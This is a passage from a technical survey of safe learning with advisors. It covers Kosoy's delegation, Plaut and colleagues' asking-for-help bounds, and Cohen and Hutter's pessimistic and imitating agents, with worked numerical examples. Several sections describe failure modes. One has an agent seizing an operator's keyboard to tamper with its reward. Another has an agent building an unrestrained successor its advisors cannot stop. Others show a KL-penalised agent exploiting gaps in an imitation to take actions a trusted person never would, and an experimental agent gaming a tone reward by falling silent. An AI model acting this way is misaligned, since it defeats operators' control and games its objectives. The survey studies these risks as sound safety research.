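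The theory predicts a threshold for hostile advice. Suppose the best machine wins 90% of the time in the true bandit, while a false bandit on the list has a different best machine, which wins 30% of the time. The advisor shows some honest outcomes and some dishonest ones with a 30% win rate. The learner treats them all as outcomes of the best machine, so it compares the overall win rate with 90% and 30%. The false bandit fits better if the overall rate is below about 64%, which happens when more than about 43% of the outcomes are dishonest. Past this point, more evidence makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer, and its regret is linear.

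A learner can protect itself by estimating how reliable the advisor is. In another test, with 20 actions, the advisor took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. When the advisor's outcomes could be informative, the trusting learner had high regret throughout. A learner that also modelled the advisor's reliability eventually ignored the advisor and learned from its own experience.

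That remedy is available because a bandit has no traps. If Kosoy's agent decided its advisor was unreliable, it would have no safe way to gather its own experience.

### Delegation in Kosoy's later research plans

In 2018 Kosoy still made delegation central to a plan for AI alignment research, as a partial answer to both traps and corrupt states. Kosoy intended to allow for gradual corruption by limiting how far the agent's behaviour may differ from the advisor's. If no course of events is more than ten times as likely under the agent as under the advisor, and the advisor has a 0.01% chance of disaster, the agent's chance is at most 0.1%. An advisor who occasionally makes mistakes would then be acceptable.

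Kosoy's updated plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), still lists traps as an open problem, but delegation is not among the three research directions it proposes for them. One is about agents that learn to reason better by running programs and observing the results. Another is about approximate planning, because finding even a nearly optimal policy under uncertainty is computationally intractable in general when there are traps.

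The remaining direction, "expanding safety envelope", comes closest to delegation. It replaces the advisor with a set of actions that the agent knows to be safe from the start. By trying these, the agent may discover other safe actions, which it can then try in turn. The benchmark is the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent can discover this way. In "Heaven or Hell or Purgatory", the agent learns nothing about the other two actions by waiting, so it and the benchmark policy both wait forever, and the agent has no regret for missing Heaven.

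The 2023 plan also describes an alignment proposal in which an AI infers a person's goals and pursues them directly. Kosoy considers it an advantage that people need not understand the AI's plans. An agent limited to actions its advisor might take lacks this advantage.

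## Can the agent stop asking when it never meets the same situation twice?

Kosoy's theorem and the roll-out method of Maillard and colleagues cover only environments with finitely many states. An agent in such an environment can ask for advice in every state if the horizon is long enough. A surgical robot cannot do this, because no two patients are exactly alike. It has to judge how far advice about one patient applies to the next.

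Benjamin Plaut is the lead author of two papers on this problem. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* builds on that result to bound the reward the agent loses in an MDP.

### Regret as a chance of catastrophe

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, regret is the advisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. Each chance is the product of the payoffs from every step, where a payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before. Both chances are calculated on the states that the agent actually meets.

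Total regret therefore has to be subconstant, meaning that it approaches zero as the horizon T grows. A constant bound is not enough, because if the advisor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1/T on each step, the risks add up to 1. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps safely is then (1 − 1/T)^T, which is about 37% at a million steps and doesn't improve with a longer horizon. If the risk per step is T^(−5/4) instead, the total risk falls from about 3% at a million steps to 0.3% at ten billion.

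Sums like these are easier to work with than products. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that regret is at most the sum of the agent's extra risks, so an algorithm that drives this sum to zero also drives regret to zero.

The agent never sees its payoffs. A driver who gets home safely doesn't find out whether the trip carried a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million. The agent therefore has to learn everything from the advisor's answers.

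### Why a perfectly safe advisor is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries grows sublinearly with the horizon, worst-case regret tends to 1. The agent may therefore be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the advisor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls at a constant rate L to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. The advisor knows the result of every toss and always takes the safe action. Since both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the payoffs in neighbouring sections join up whatever the results, so the agent learns nothing about other sections from the advisor's answer in one.

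The agent can only guess in sections where it has never asked, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of L/(4f) across a section. If the agent has asked in only a few sections, its average risk is about L/(8f) per step, or LT/(8f) in total.

The number of sections determines whether this is fatal. If there are fewer sections than the agent's Q queries, it can ask once in each. If there are T sections, each wrong action adds so little risk that an agent could be wrong on every step and still avoid catastrophe with probability at least about e^(−L/2), which is 61% for L = 1. The proof therefore uses about √(QT) sections, which is far more than Q, so most sections never receive a query, but far less than T, so the total risk keeps growing with the horizon.

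The table gives approximate figures for an agent that makes T^(2/3) queries, with L = 1.

| Horizon T | Queries | Sections | Agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Advisor's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 32% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | 2% | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | 0.0004% | 100% |

The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and all future states in advance. But it describes the worst case at each horizon T, and the number of sections grows with T. In a fixed environment with 100,000 sections, an agent with a long enough horizon could ask once in each section and never again.

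### Advice that carries over to similar states

An agent that never sees the same state twice needs some reason to reuse old advice. Plaut and his co-authors assume what they call local generalization. Each state s is a list of n numbers, and π is the advisor's policy. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖,

where μ is the payoff and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. The left side is the difference it makes, in state s, to follow the advice for s′ instead of the advice for s.

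Suppose a program examines spots on X-rays and chooses between ordering a biopsy and waiting. The state is the spot's diameter. The advisor is a doctor who orders a biopsy for every spot above 5 mm and otherwise waits. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, waiting on a 5.2 mm spot, as the doctor would on a 4.9 mm spot, adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the risk.

Whether the local generalization assumption holds depends on how the designer encodes the state. Plaut and colleagues consider a cancer risk that jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are then close in size but very different in risk, so an encoding that uses only size violates the assumption. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

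If the advisor always takes the safest action, local generalization follows from a more familiar condition, that the payoff of any one action changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Take two states s and s′ at distance d, and suppose the agent follows the advice for s′ in s. The payoff of that action is at most Ld lower in s than in s′. In s′, the action is at least as good as the advice for s, whose payoff is at most Ld lower in s′ than in s. The agent therefore loses at most 2Ld compared with following the advice for s.

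The agent needs local generalization, but the assumption is not enough by itself, since the payoffs in the coin-toss proof satisfy it. To show that it is needed, Plaut, Zhu and Russell construct a case in which any action other than the advisor's is fatal. The advisor takes action b in one hidden section and action a everywhere else. With 100,000 sections and 10,000 queries, the agent has at most a 10% chance of asking in the hidden section. About ten of a million random states fall there, so an agent that hasn't asked there will almost certainly make a fatal mistake.

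### How complicated can the advisor's policy be?

In the hidden-section example, the advisor's policy is simple, but the agent can lose everything through a single mistake. Each mistake does little harm in the coin-toss proof, but the advisor's policy is so irregular that the agent makes too many. The positive results therefore assume local generalization, which limits the harm from a mistake, and a limit on the policy's complexity.

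To limit complexity, Plaut and his co-authors assume that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the advisor's. They measure the complexity of this set in one of two ways, both standard in learning theory.

The VC dimension of a set of policies, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of states for which the set contains every possible combination of two actions. For example, the set of all policies that order a biopsy for spots above some size threshold has a VC dimension of 1. For any single spot, one threshold leads to a biopsy and another to waiting, but no threshold leads to a biopsy for the smaller of two spots and waiting for the larger. In the coin-toss proof, every combination of coins gives a different policy, so the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

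The Littlestone dimension of a set of policies is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make in the following game. In each round, the opponent names a state, the learner predicts the advisor's action, and the opponent then announces what the advisor would do. The opponent may contradict the learner every time, as long as at least one policy in the set agrees with all the announcements so far. With a set of 1,024 policies, for example, a learner that always predicts the action favoured by the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes.

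Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. If the threshold lies between 0 and 10 mm, the opponent can start with a 5 mm spot and contradict the learner's prediction, which halves the range of possible thresholds. The opponent can force another mistake each time by choosing the middle of the remaining range. After 20 mistakes the range is about 0.00001 mm wide, but the opponent can still force more.

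This opponent has to place each state very precisely. The theorems for finite VC dimension rule this out by assuming that the states are σ-smooth for some σ between 0 and 1. That is, the probability that the next state falls in any region is at most 1/σ times the region's probability under a fixed baseline distribution. If the baseline is uniform over 10 mm and σ is 0.01, the opponent can confine the next spot to a range of 0.1 mm but no smaller. After ten forced mistakes, the threshold lies in a range of about 0.01 mm, and the next spot has at most about a 10% chance of falling there.

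Sublinear regret is possible in ordinary online prediction if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the states are smooth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that under either condition, an agent with an advisor and local generalization can avoid catastrophe with a sublinear number of queries. In this sense, adding catastrophic risk does not make the learning problem harder.

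For thresholds, even the smoothness assumption can be dropped. The opponent can still force endless mistakes, but it does so by choosing states ever closer to the threshold, where old advice is nearly right. When the state is a single number, the agent can divide the line into buckets of length 1/g, ask once in each bucket it visits, and reuse the answer there. After using a bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in the half that has no answer.

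A bucket produces wrong answers only if the advisor's action changes somewhere inside it. It then produces at most T/g wrong answers, each adding at most L/g to the regret. The regret from wrong answers halves after each split, so the total regret from one change of action is at most 2LT/g². With g = T^(3/4), L = 1 and states between 0 and 1, this is 0.002 at a million steps, and the agent makes at most about 158,000 queries. It is an open question whether every set of policies with a finite VC dimension allows such a result without smoothness.

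### When does the agent ask?

The main algorithm works for states with any number of dimensions. The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the known set, and gives each policy the same weight. With two actions, each step of the version by Plaut and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The agent predicts the advisor's action by a weighted vote. If policies with 70% of the weight favour a biopsy, it predicts a biopsy with probability 0.7.
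2. It searches its record of unfamiliar states for those in which the advisor took the predicted action, and finds the one nearest to the present state.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or if there is none, the agent asks the advisor. It carries out the answer and adds the present state to the record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
5. On every step, familiar or not, it also asks with a small fixed probability in order to improve its predictions. It then multiplies the weight of each policy that disagrees with the answer by 1/e, or about 0.37.

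On a familiar step, the agent carries out its own prediction even if it has asked at random.

Suppose ε is 0.5 mm, the agent has recorded that the doctor waited on a 4.2 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 6.1 mm spot, and the next spot is 6 mm. If the agent predicts a biopsy, it goes ahead because the 6.1 mm spot is close enough. If it predicts waiting, it asks, because the nearest spot with that answer is 1.8 mm away and the biopsy ordered for the 6.1 mm spot is no evidence that waiting is safe.

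The agent can still make a mistake close to the doctor's threshold. If its record shows that the doctor waited on a 4.9 mm spot, it may wait on a 5.2 mm spot without asking. Local generalization limits how much harm such a mistake can do.

With more than two actions, the agent can run one copy of the algorithm per action, each predicting whether the advisor would take that action. In the version by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent asks the advisor if any copy calls for a query or if no copy predicts that the advisor would take its action. The bounds on regret and the number of queries then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

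### Learning from a sample of the answers

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee using three reductions. A reduction turns any algorithm with a guarantee for one problem into an algorithm with a guarantee for another. A designer can therefore replace the weighted vote with any other prediction method that meets the same conditions.

The method takes a learner that sees the advisor's action after every step and changes it to ask with probability k/T at each step, so that it asks on k of the T steps on average. The new learner updates only on the steps when it asks. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes on average at most (T/k) × R(k) mistakes in T steps.

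Suppose the set of policies has a Littlestone dimension of 10, so a learner that sees every answer makes at most 10 mistakes. If it sees a random 1% of the answers, it makes at most 10 mistakes on those steps. These are a fair sample of all the steps because the learner makes each prediction before it sees the answer, so on average it makes at most 1,000 mistakes in total.

This step of the argument needs a better prediction bound than the usual one, which allows about √k mistakes in k steps. At that rate, there could be about T/√k mistakes over all T steps, which is at least 1,000 when T is a million. For the total harm to vanish, ε would have to be well below 0.001. If the state has two dimensions, covering a square with states that close together takes about a million queries, so the agent would ask on every step.

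The advisor's policy belongs to the known set, so at least one policy in the set never makes a mistake. The number of mistakes in k steps is then at most d if the set has Littlestone dimension d, or of order d log k + 1/σ if it has VC dimension d.

The 2024 bound on the number of mistakes contains a factor of 1/p², where p is the probability of a random query, while the 2025 bound contains only 1/p. Ignoring the other factors, to guarantee at most 100 mistakes, the agent must make random queries on 10% of steps under the 2024 analysis but only 1% under the 2025 analysis.

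### Why few mistakes do little harm

The next reduction adds the distance check. When the agent predicts wrongly in an unfamiliar state, it asks and does no harm. In a familiar state, the advisor took the same action in some state within distance ε, so a wrong prediction adds at most Lε to the risk. The total extra risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of wrong predictions.

The check also adds queries, because the agent sometimes asks about an unfamiliar state even when its prediction is correct. It does so only if no recorded state within a distance ε has the same answer. The states that trigger these queries and share an answer are therefore all more than ε apart. If the observed states span a distance D, there is room for on the order of (D/ε)^n such states for each action. On a line of length 1 with ε = 0.001, for example, about 1,000 fit.

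Queries that follow a wrong prediction can lie much closer together. If the agent predicts "wait" for a 6 mm spot, it asks even though it already has the answer "biopsy" for a 6.1 mm spot. But these queries can't outnumber the wrong predictions. Adding k for the random queries gives a bound on the total number of queries.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

So far the comparison has used only the agent's own states, which would treat a driver who is already in the ditch too kindly. The remaining reduction deals with this. It uses the split of regret into a state-based and an action-based part. With s_t and a_t for the agent's state and action as before, s*_t for the advisor's state on a separate run and r for the reward, regret in an MDP is the expected value of

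[Σ r(s*_t, π(s*_t)) − Σ r(s_t, π(s_t))] + [Σ r(s_t, π(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)].

The first bracket is the state-based part, and the second is the action-based part.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the action-based part is at most the number of steps on which the agent takes a different action from the advisor's. If the rewards themselves satisfy local generalization, this part is also at most R, the bound on total extra risk from the catastrophe model.

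The state-based part requires local generalization for the movement between states, meaning that using advice from a state at distance d can change the probability of reaching any group of next states by at most Ld. The proof also depends on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Because the payoffs can't affect what the agent does, its guarantee in the catastrophe model holds for all permitted payoffs at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose the payoffs after the agent's behavior is fixed. For each step, they pick a group of states and define the payoff as the probability that the next state falls in that group. The catastrophe guarantee then implies that, at every step, the agent's chance of being in any group of states is at most R below the advisor's.

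This roughly means that the agent has a probability of at most R of having left the course the advisor would have taken. In the worst case it then loses everything for the rest of the run, so the state-based part is at most TR. If R is 0.03 and the run lasts a million steps, this bound is 30,000.

The algorithm needs no change for this step. A robot that never leaves its charging bay avoids catastrophe but fails the stronger requirement, because it earns nothing, and under some payoffs that is much worse than following the advisor. An algorithm with a guarantee for all permitted payoffs must follow the advisor closely enough to earn nearly the same reward.

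### The bounds in numbers

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and the number of random queries to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For sets of policies with VC dimension d, regret is then at most of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

and the number of queries is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[D^n]),

where E[D^n] is the expected value of D^n. For finite Littlestone dimension, the same bounds hold without the 1/σ terms.

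The table shows how the main quantities depend on the number of dimensions at a horizon of a million steps, with L set to 1. It leaves out constants and the factors in brackets.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity distance ε | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Wrong predictions | 32 | 1.9 |
| Total extra risk in the catastrophe model | 3% | 53% |
| Regret in the MDP | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Queries | 32,000 | 534,000 |
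| Horizon at which average regret falls to 1% | 10^8 | 10^44 |

With one dimension, the agent asks on about 3% of steps and loses about 3% of the available reward. With ten, it asks on more than half of the steps and may still lose more than half of the reward. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large.

Dimension matters so much because the agent has to cover the space with queries. If each of ten numbers can be high or low, there are already 1,024 combinations. A 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko for infinitely many states has the same exponent even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, so permanent mistakes are not the cause. Liaw and Plaut likewise consider their bound for an agent without an advisor most meaningful in low dimensions.

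The table leaves out the factor d log T + 1/σ, which is about 15 at a million steps when d = 1 and σ = 1. Including it raises the one-dimensional regret bound to about 470,000, nearly half of the available reward. At ten billion steps, the bound is about 8% of the available reward.

However, Plaut and colleagues chose their settings partly to keep the formulas simple, and their reductions allow slightly better choices. If the number of random queries and ε^(−n) are both set to T^(2n/(2n+1)), regret and queries are also of that order, apart from the same factors. At a million steps, this is about 10,000 in one dimension and 518,000 in ten. The change would help considerably with a one-dimensional problem, but the guarantee would still be of little use in high dimensions.

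The paper describes the environment as unbounded, but its bound on queries grows with the distance D that the states span. If a one-dimensional state drifts like a random walk, it covers a distance of about √T in T steps, and the bound is no longer sublinear in T. In ten dimensions, doubling D multiplies the term D^n by 1,024.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full encoding of the states, but it must measure exactly how far the current state is from the nearest relevant one in its record. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

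Small errors in the detector could outweigh the rest of the risk. In the one-dimensional example, the agent makes about 32 wrong predictions in a million steps, and the theorem limits their total harm to about 3%. If the detector wrongly treated the state as familiar in 1% of these cases, and each such error were fatal, those errors alone would add a risk of about 27%.

The agent must also know a set of policies that contains the advisor's, and the advisor must always take the same action in the same state. A human advisor might instead act at random on 1% of steps. If the advisor chose between two actions with equal probability on those steps, it would depart from its usual policy about 5,000 times in a million steps, and no policy in the set could predict those departures.

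The agent may also need a lot of computation. If the policy class has finite VC dimension d, the agent's list may need up to (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of steps. At a million steps, that is 41 million policies for d = 1 and about 1.7 × 10^15 for d = 2. Plaut and colleagues point to methods that avoid writing out the list, but leave applying them to future work.

In an MDP, local generalization is also a stronger condition than it may appear, because it compares the probabilities of next states rather than the distances between them. Suppose two steering angles lead to car positions one centimetre apart. If the car's movement is perfectly predictable, the two angles never lead to the same next state, so the condition counts the difference as the largest possible. If random disturbances shift the car by about a metre in either direction, the probabilities differ by only about 0.4%.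 In a fully predictable world, any two states whose advice leads to different results must be at least 1/L apart.

Finally, the agent starts with no data and learns only by asking. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of queries. Their agent also can't learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. They note that people do, as when someone becomes more careful about food after food poisoning.

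### Matching the advisor and no more

The guarantee compares the agent only with its advisor. If the advisor in the warehouse always sends the robot down the long corridor, an agent that learns to do the same has no regret. The agent sees no rewards, so it cannot discover that the short corridor is better.

Kosoy's agent, which is measured against the optimal policy, can learn this from the rewards only if the advisor sometimes takes the short corridor. An advisor who never takes it is not ε-sane, so Kosoy's theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

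The weaker benchmark has an advantage when the advisor isn't perfectly safe, a case Kosoy's theorem excludes. Plaut and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about how safe the advisor is. If the advisor has a 1% chance of ruining a run and the agent's extra risk is 3%, the agent's total risk is at most about 4%.

For one-dimensional states, regret grows as T^(3/4), the same power of the horizon as in Kosoy's bound. But ignoring constants, Kosoy's agent delegates about 32 times at an effective horizon of a million steps, while Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help about 32,000 times. Kosoy's agent needs so few answers because each one helps it choose between complete descriptions of the environment. Plaut and colleagues' agent has no such descriptions to choose between, so it can use an answer only to predict the advisor and to judge which nearby states are familiar.

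## What can be guaranteed when the agent is pessimistic or only imitates?

Kosoy's theorem requires a finite number of states, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues, which asks for help when it is far from any state it knows, requires a good way to measure distance between states. Michael Cohen and several co-authors have worked on agents that need neither. In their models, the next event may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent is never in the same situation twice. The agent has a list of possible worlds or advisors, which may be infinite, and assumes only that the true one is on it.

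In exchange, these agents have a weaker guarantee, since no theorem shows that they approach optimal reward in a world with traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains why such a guarantee would be dangerous. Suppose an agent's performance is sure to converge to the best possible in every computable world. Unless the true world offers near-maximal reward forever, the agent eventually makes every event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible to it. This standard is also weak because, like regret relative to past errors, it measures the agent only against the best it can still do from where it has ended up.

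Kosoy avoids this result by considering only finite MDPs and assuming that the advisor sometimes takes an optimal action. Cohen and his co-authors don't assume that the advisor is any good. They aim for an agent that does about as well as its advisor and causes no disaster that the advisor would not cause.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considers only its most probable world models, taking just enough of them for their combined current probability to exceed a threshold β. It chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across these models.

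Suppose a warehouse robot has always used a corridor and could now use a new goods lift. It has three world models, and values lie between 0 and 1.

| | Lift is fast | Lift is slow | Lift destroys the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Value of using the corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of using the lift | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

If β is 0.95, the first two models are enough. The lift is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the robot takes it and accepts a 3% chance of destruction. If β is 0.99, the robot must include the third model. The lift's worst case is then 0, so the robot prefers the corridor.

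To decide whether to delegate, the agent samples one world model and one advisor model from its posterior. It computes the value of following that advisor in that world, and delegates if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin between 0 and 2.

Suppose β is 0.99 and the robot thinks the advisor is equally likely to favour the lift or the corridor. If the robot draws the fast lift and an advisor who uses it, the advantage is 0.4, and the margin is smaller than that 20% of the time. With the slow lift, this happens 15% of the time. Overall, the robot delegates on about 9% of steps.

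If the advisor takes the lift and the robot survives, this refutes the third model and the robot starts using the lift itself. If the advisor stays in the corridor, the robot becomes more confident that the advisor avoids the lift, so it delegates less and less. It may never find out that the lift was safe.

The agent also delegates whenever its worst-case value is 0, which would happen if another of the models it had to include also made the corridor deadly. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards stay above some positive minimum, which ensures that the agent delegates for this reason only finitely often.

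They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the advisor's, and the agent's chance of delegating goes to zero. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't bound how long either will take. Plaut and colleagues group this result with guarantees that measure regret relative to past errors.

The agent may do better than its advisor. In one example, the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. However high β is, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run.

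### Events that have never happened before

A separate theorem protects against disasters. For any event that has not yet happened, such as a reactor overheating, one can define a second world that matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Both worlds predict the same observations until then, so no evidence can make the second world less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second world among its models. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or delegates.

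The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the doomed copy. Suppose the true world starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the doomed copy is 100 times less likely, so w is 1 in 100,000. For the bound to be 1%, β must be 0.9999999. Letting the advisor take every action for an initial period would help, because it usually makes both worlds more probable.

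The theorem holds if the advisor never causes the disaster and a program could detect it within the computing limits of the agent's world models. The designer doesn't have to describe the disaster, nor does the advisor have to recognise it. But the theorem covers only first occurrences. If the advisor once overrides a safety valve without harm, the theorem no longer applies to the agent doing the same.

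Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with rewards. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number an operator types or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary learner could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out, but a pessimistic agent judges that plan by the less favourable model, in which the reward is the operator's satisfaction and the operator is unhappy about the seizure.

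### A pessimistic agent with a rate

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a regret rate with a simpler design. Its agent maximises expected reward as usual, but believes that rewards could fall as low as −L, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little possible gain from trying anything new and a risk of large losses. It hands control to an advisor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below.

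The agent also hands control to its advisors at random, so that it can learn from them. At step t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), and the advisors keep control for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. If γ is 0.99, advisors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% of the time around step one trillion.

Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls against the best advisor at about order T^(2/3). This implies a bound of only about T^(5/6) on the plain sum, which is still sublinear but weaker than their description of the regret as growing only slightly faster than T^(2/3). As in the 2020 paper, this regret is relative to past errors.

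To guarantee that the agent never causes the event before an advisor does, L must be at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is an unknown constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L, and the bound on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. If K is 20, the required L is about a million, leaving out C. If γ is also 0.99 and the true world has an initial probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound allows about 700 million safety handovers.

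The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may also avoid achievements that its advisors could not match. No computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that an advisor might be unable to stop this.

### Acting only where models of the advisor agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that uses no rewards and tries only to behave as the advisor would. Any shortfall in the advisor's performance therefore carries over to the agent, but the agent needs no model of the world.

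The agent has a list of models of the advisor and updates their probabilities each time it delegates. A model is a leading model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable models. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and delegates with the remaining probability.

Suppose one leading model predicts that the advisor takes the corridor with probability 0.7 and the lift with probability 0.3, while another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then takes the corridor with probability 0.4, takes the lift with probability 0.3, and delegates with probability 0.3. If a third leading model predicts that the advisor never takes the lift, the agent won't take it either, and delegates with probability 0.6.

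Let w now be the initial probability of the true model of the advisor. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the leading models. As long as it does, the agent never takes an action the advisor would never take.

If θ is the probability of delegating on a given step, and there are A actions, the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

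The sum is finite, so θ goes to zero and the expected number of delegations grows no faster than T^(2/3). But the constant is enormous. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the lead with probability 99%, and the bound on the sum is 4.8 × 10^15. The limit on delegations therefore falls below one per step only after about 4.8 × 10^15 steps.

The agent did far better in a simulation, where it chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It used a list of about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. A client would quit once the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the agent delegated an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the clients' requests.

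Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of any bad event in terms of its probability when the advisor always acts. While the true model is in the lead, the agent is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the advisor to take any given action, counting the steps on which it delegates. These factors multiply over a run. The bound approaches zero very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the advisor. With the same settings and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the advisor is less than about 1 in 10^7,000,000. In practice, the theorem therefore protects against little except things the advisor would never do.

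The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and the true model of the advisor must be on the list.

### Staying close to an imitation

Developers of language models commonly combine imitation with rewards. They first train a base policy to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from the base policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty becomes unreliable when the base policy is only a learned model of people the designer trusts.

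The penalty uses KL divergence, measured here in nats. If the agent always behaves in a way that the base policy would with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). A total budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent settle on behaviour that the base policy would show in one conversation out of 22,000, and a budget of 20 nats lets it settle on behaviour that the base policy would show in one out of 485 million.

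Suppose a trusted person would never open a certain valve, but the imitation assigns a 1% probability to opening it because there is too little evidence to rule that out. An agent that opens the valve 1% of the time matches the imitation exactly and incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the trusted person is infinite.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. One hypothesis is that the person behaves as usual until some new event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Like the doomed copy of the world, this hypothesis fits all the past data as well as the truth does, but here it makes the agent less safe, because a careful imitator has to give it some probability and the agent can exploit that. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis is about a millionth as likely as the version without the switch. The agent can then follow it for a one-time penalty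 of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

More training data helps very little, because as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The experiment in the 2024 preprint by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as both the base policy and the environment. The agent played a teacher and received reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, as scored by another model. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost nothing to it. With 10 nats, the agent achieved this behavior only partly.

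A language model that compared the transcripts preferred the base policy's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats they made it more frequent. A low average penalty per word is therefore poor evidence of safety.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence earned a lot of reward, but that isn't why it is simple, so the result doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the systems they used were too weak to show the full failure.

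They address this by using the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base policy. The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, as long as the true model is among the leading ones. Any agent within a given budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person. If the person would never open the valve, no finite budget lets the agent open it. The agent asks for help when the leading models disagree too much for it to act within its budget.

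This rules out some superhuman performance as well as some disasters. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such a base policy. Cohen and colleagues think that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible account of what the person would do.

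## What regret is achievable when mistakes can be undone?

Pessimistic agents give up reward because they might not recover from an experiment. An agent that can start again after a mistake can let a person or a machine try, observe how well they do, and choose differently next time. The theorems for such settings concern who should decide in which situation, and several give regret bounds of order √T. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 over a million steps, compared with about 32,000 under the bounds for agents that must avoid traps.

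### Learning who should take control

*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2022) models a team that carries out a task in episodes of L steps, with each episode starting afresh. The first version was released in February 2020 and the final version in July 2022. Each step has a switching layer, in which a rule picks a team member who then chooses an action according to their own fixed policy, and an action layer, in which the environment responds to that action.

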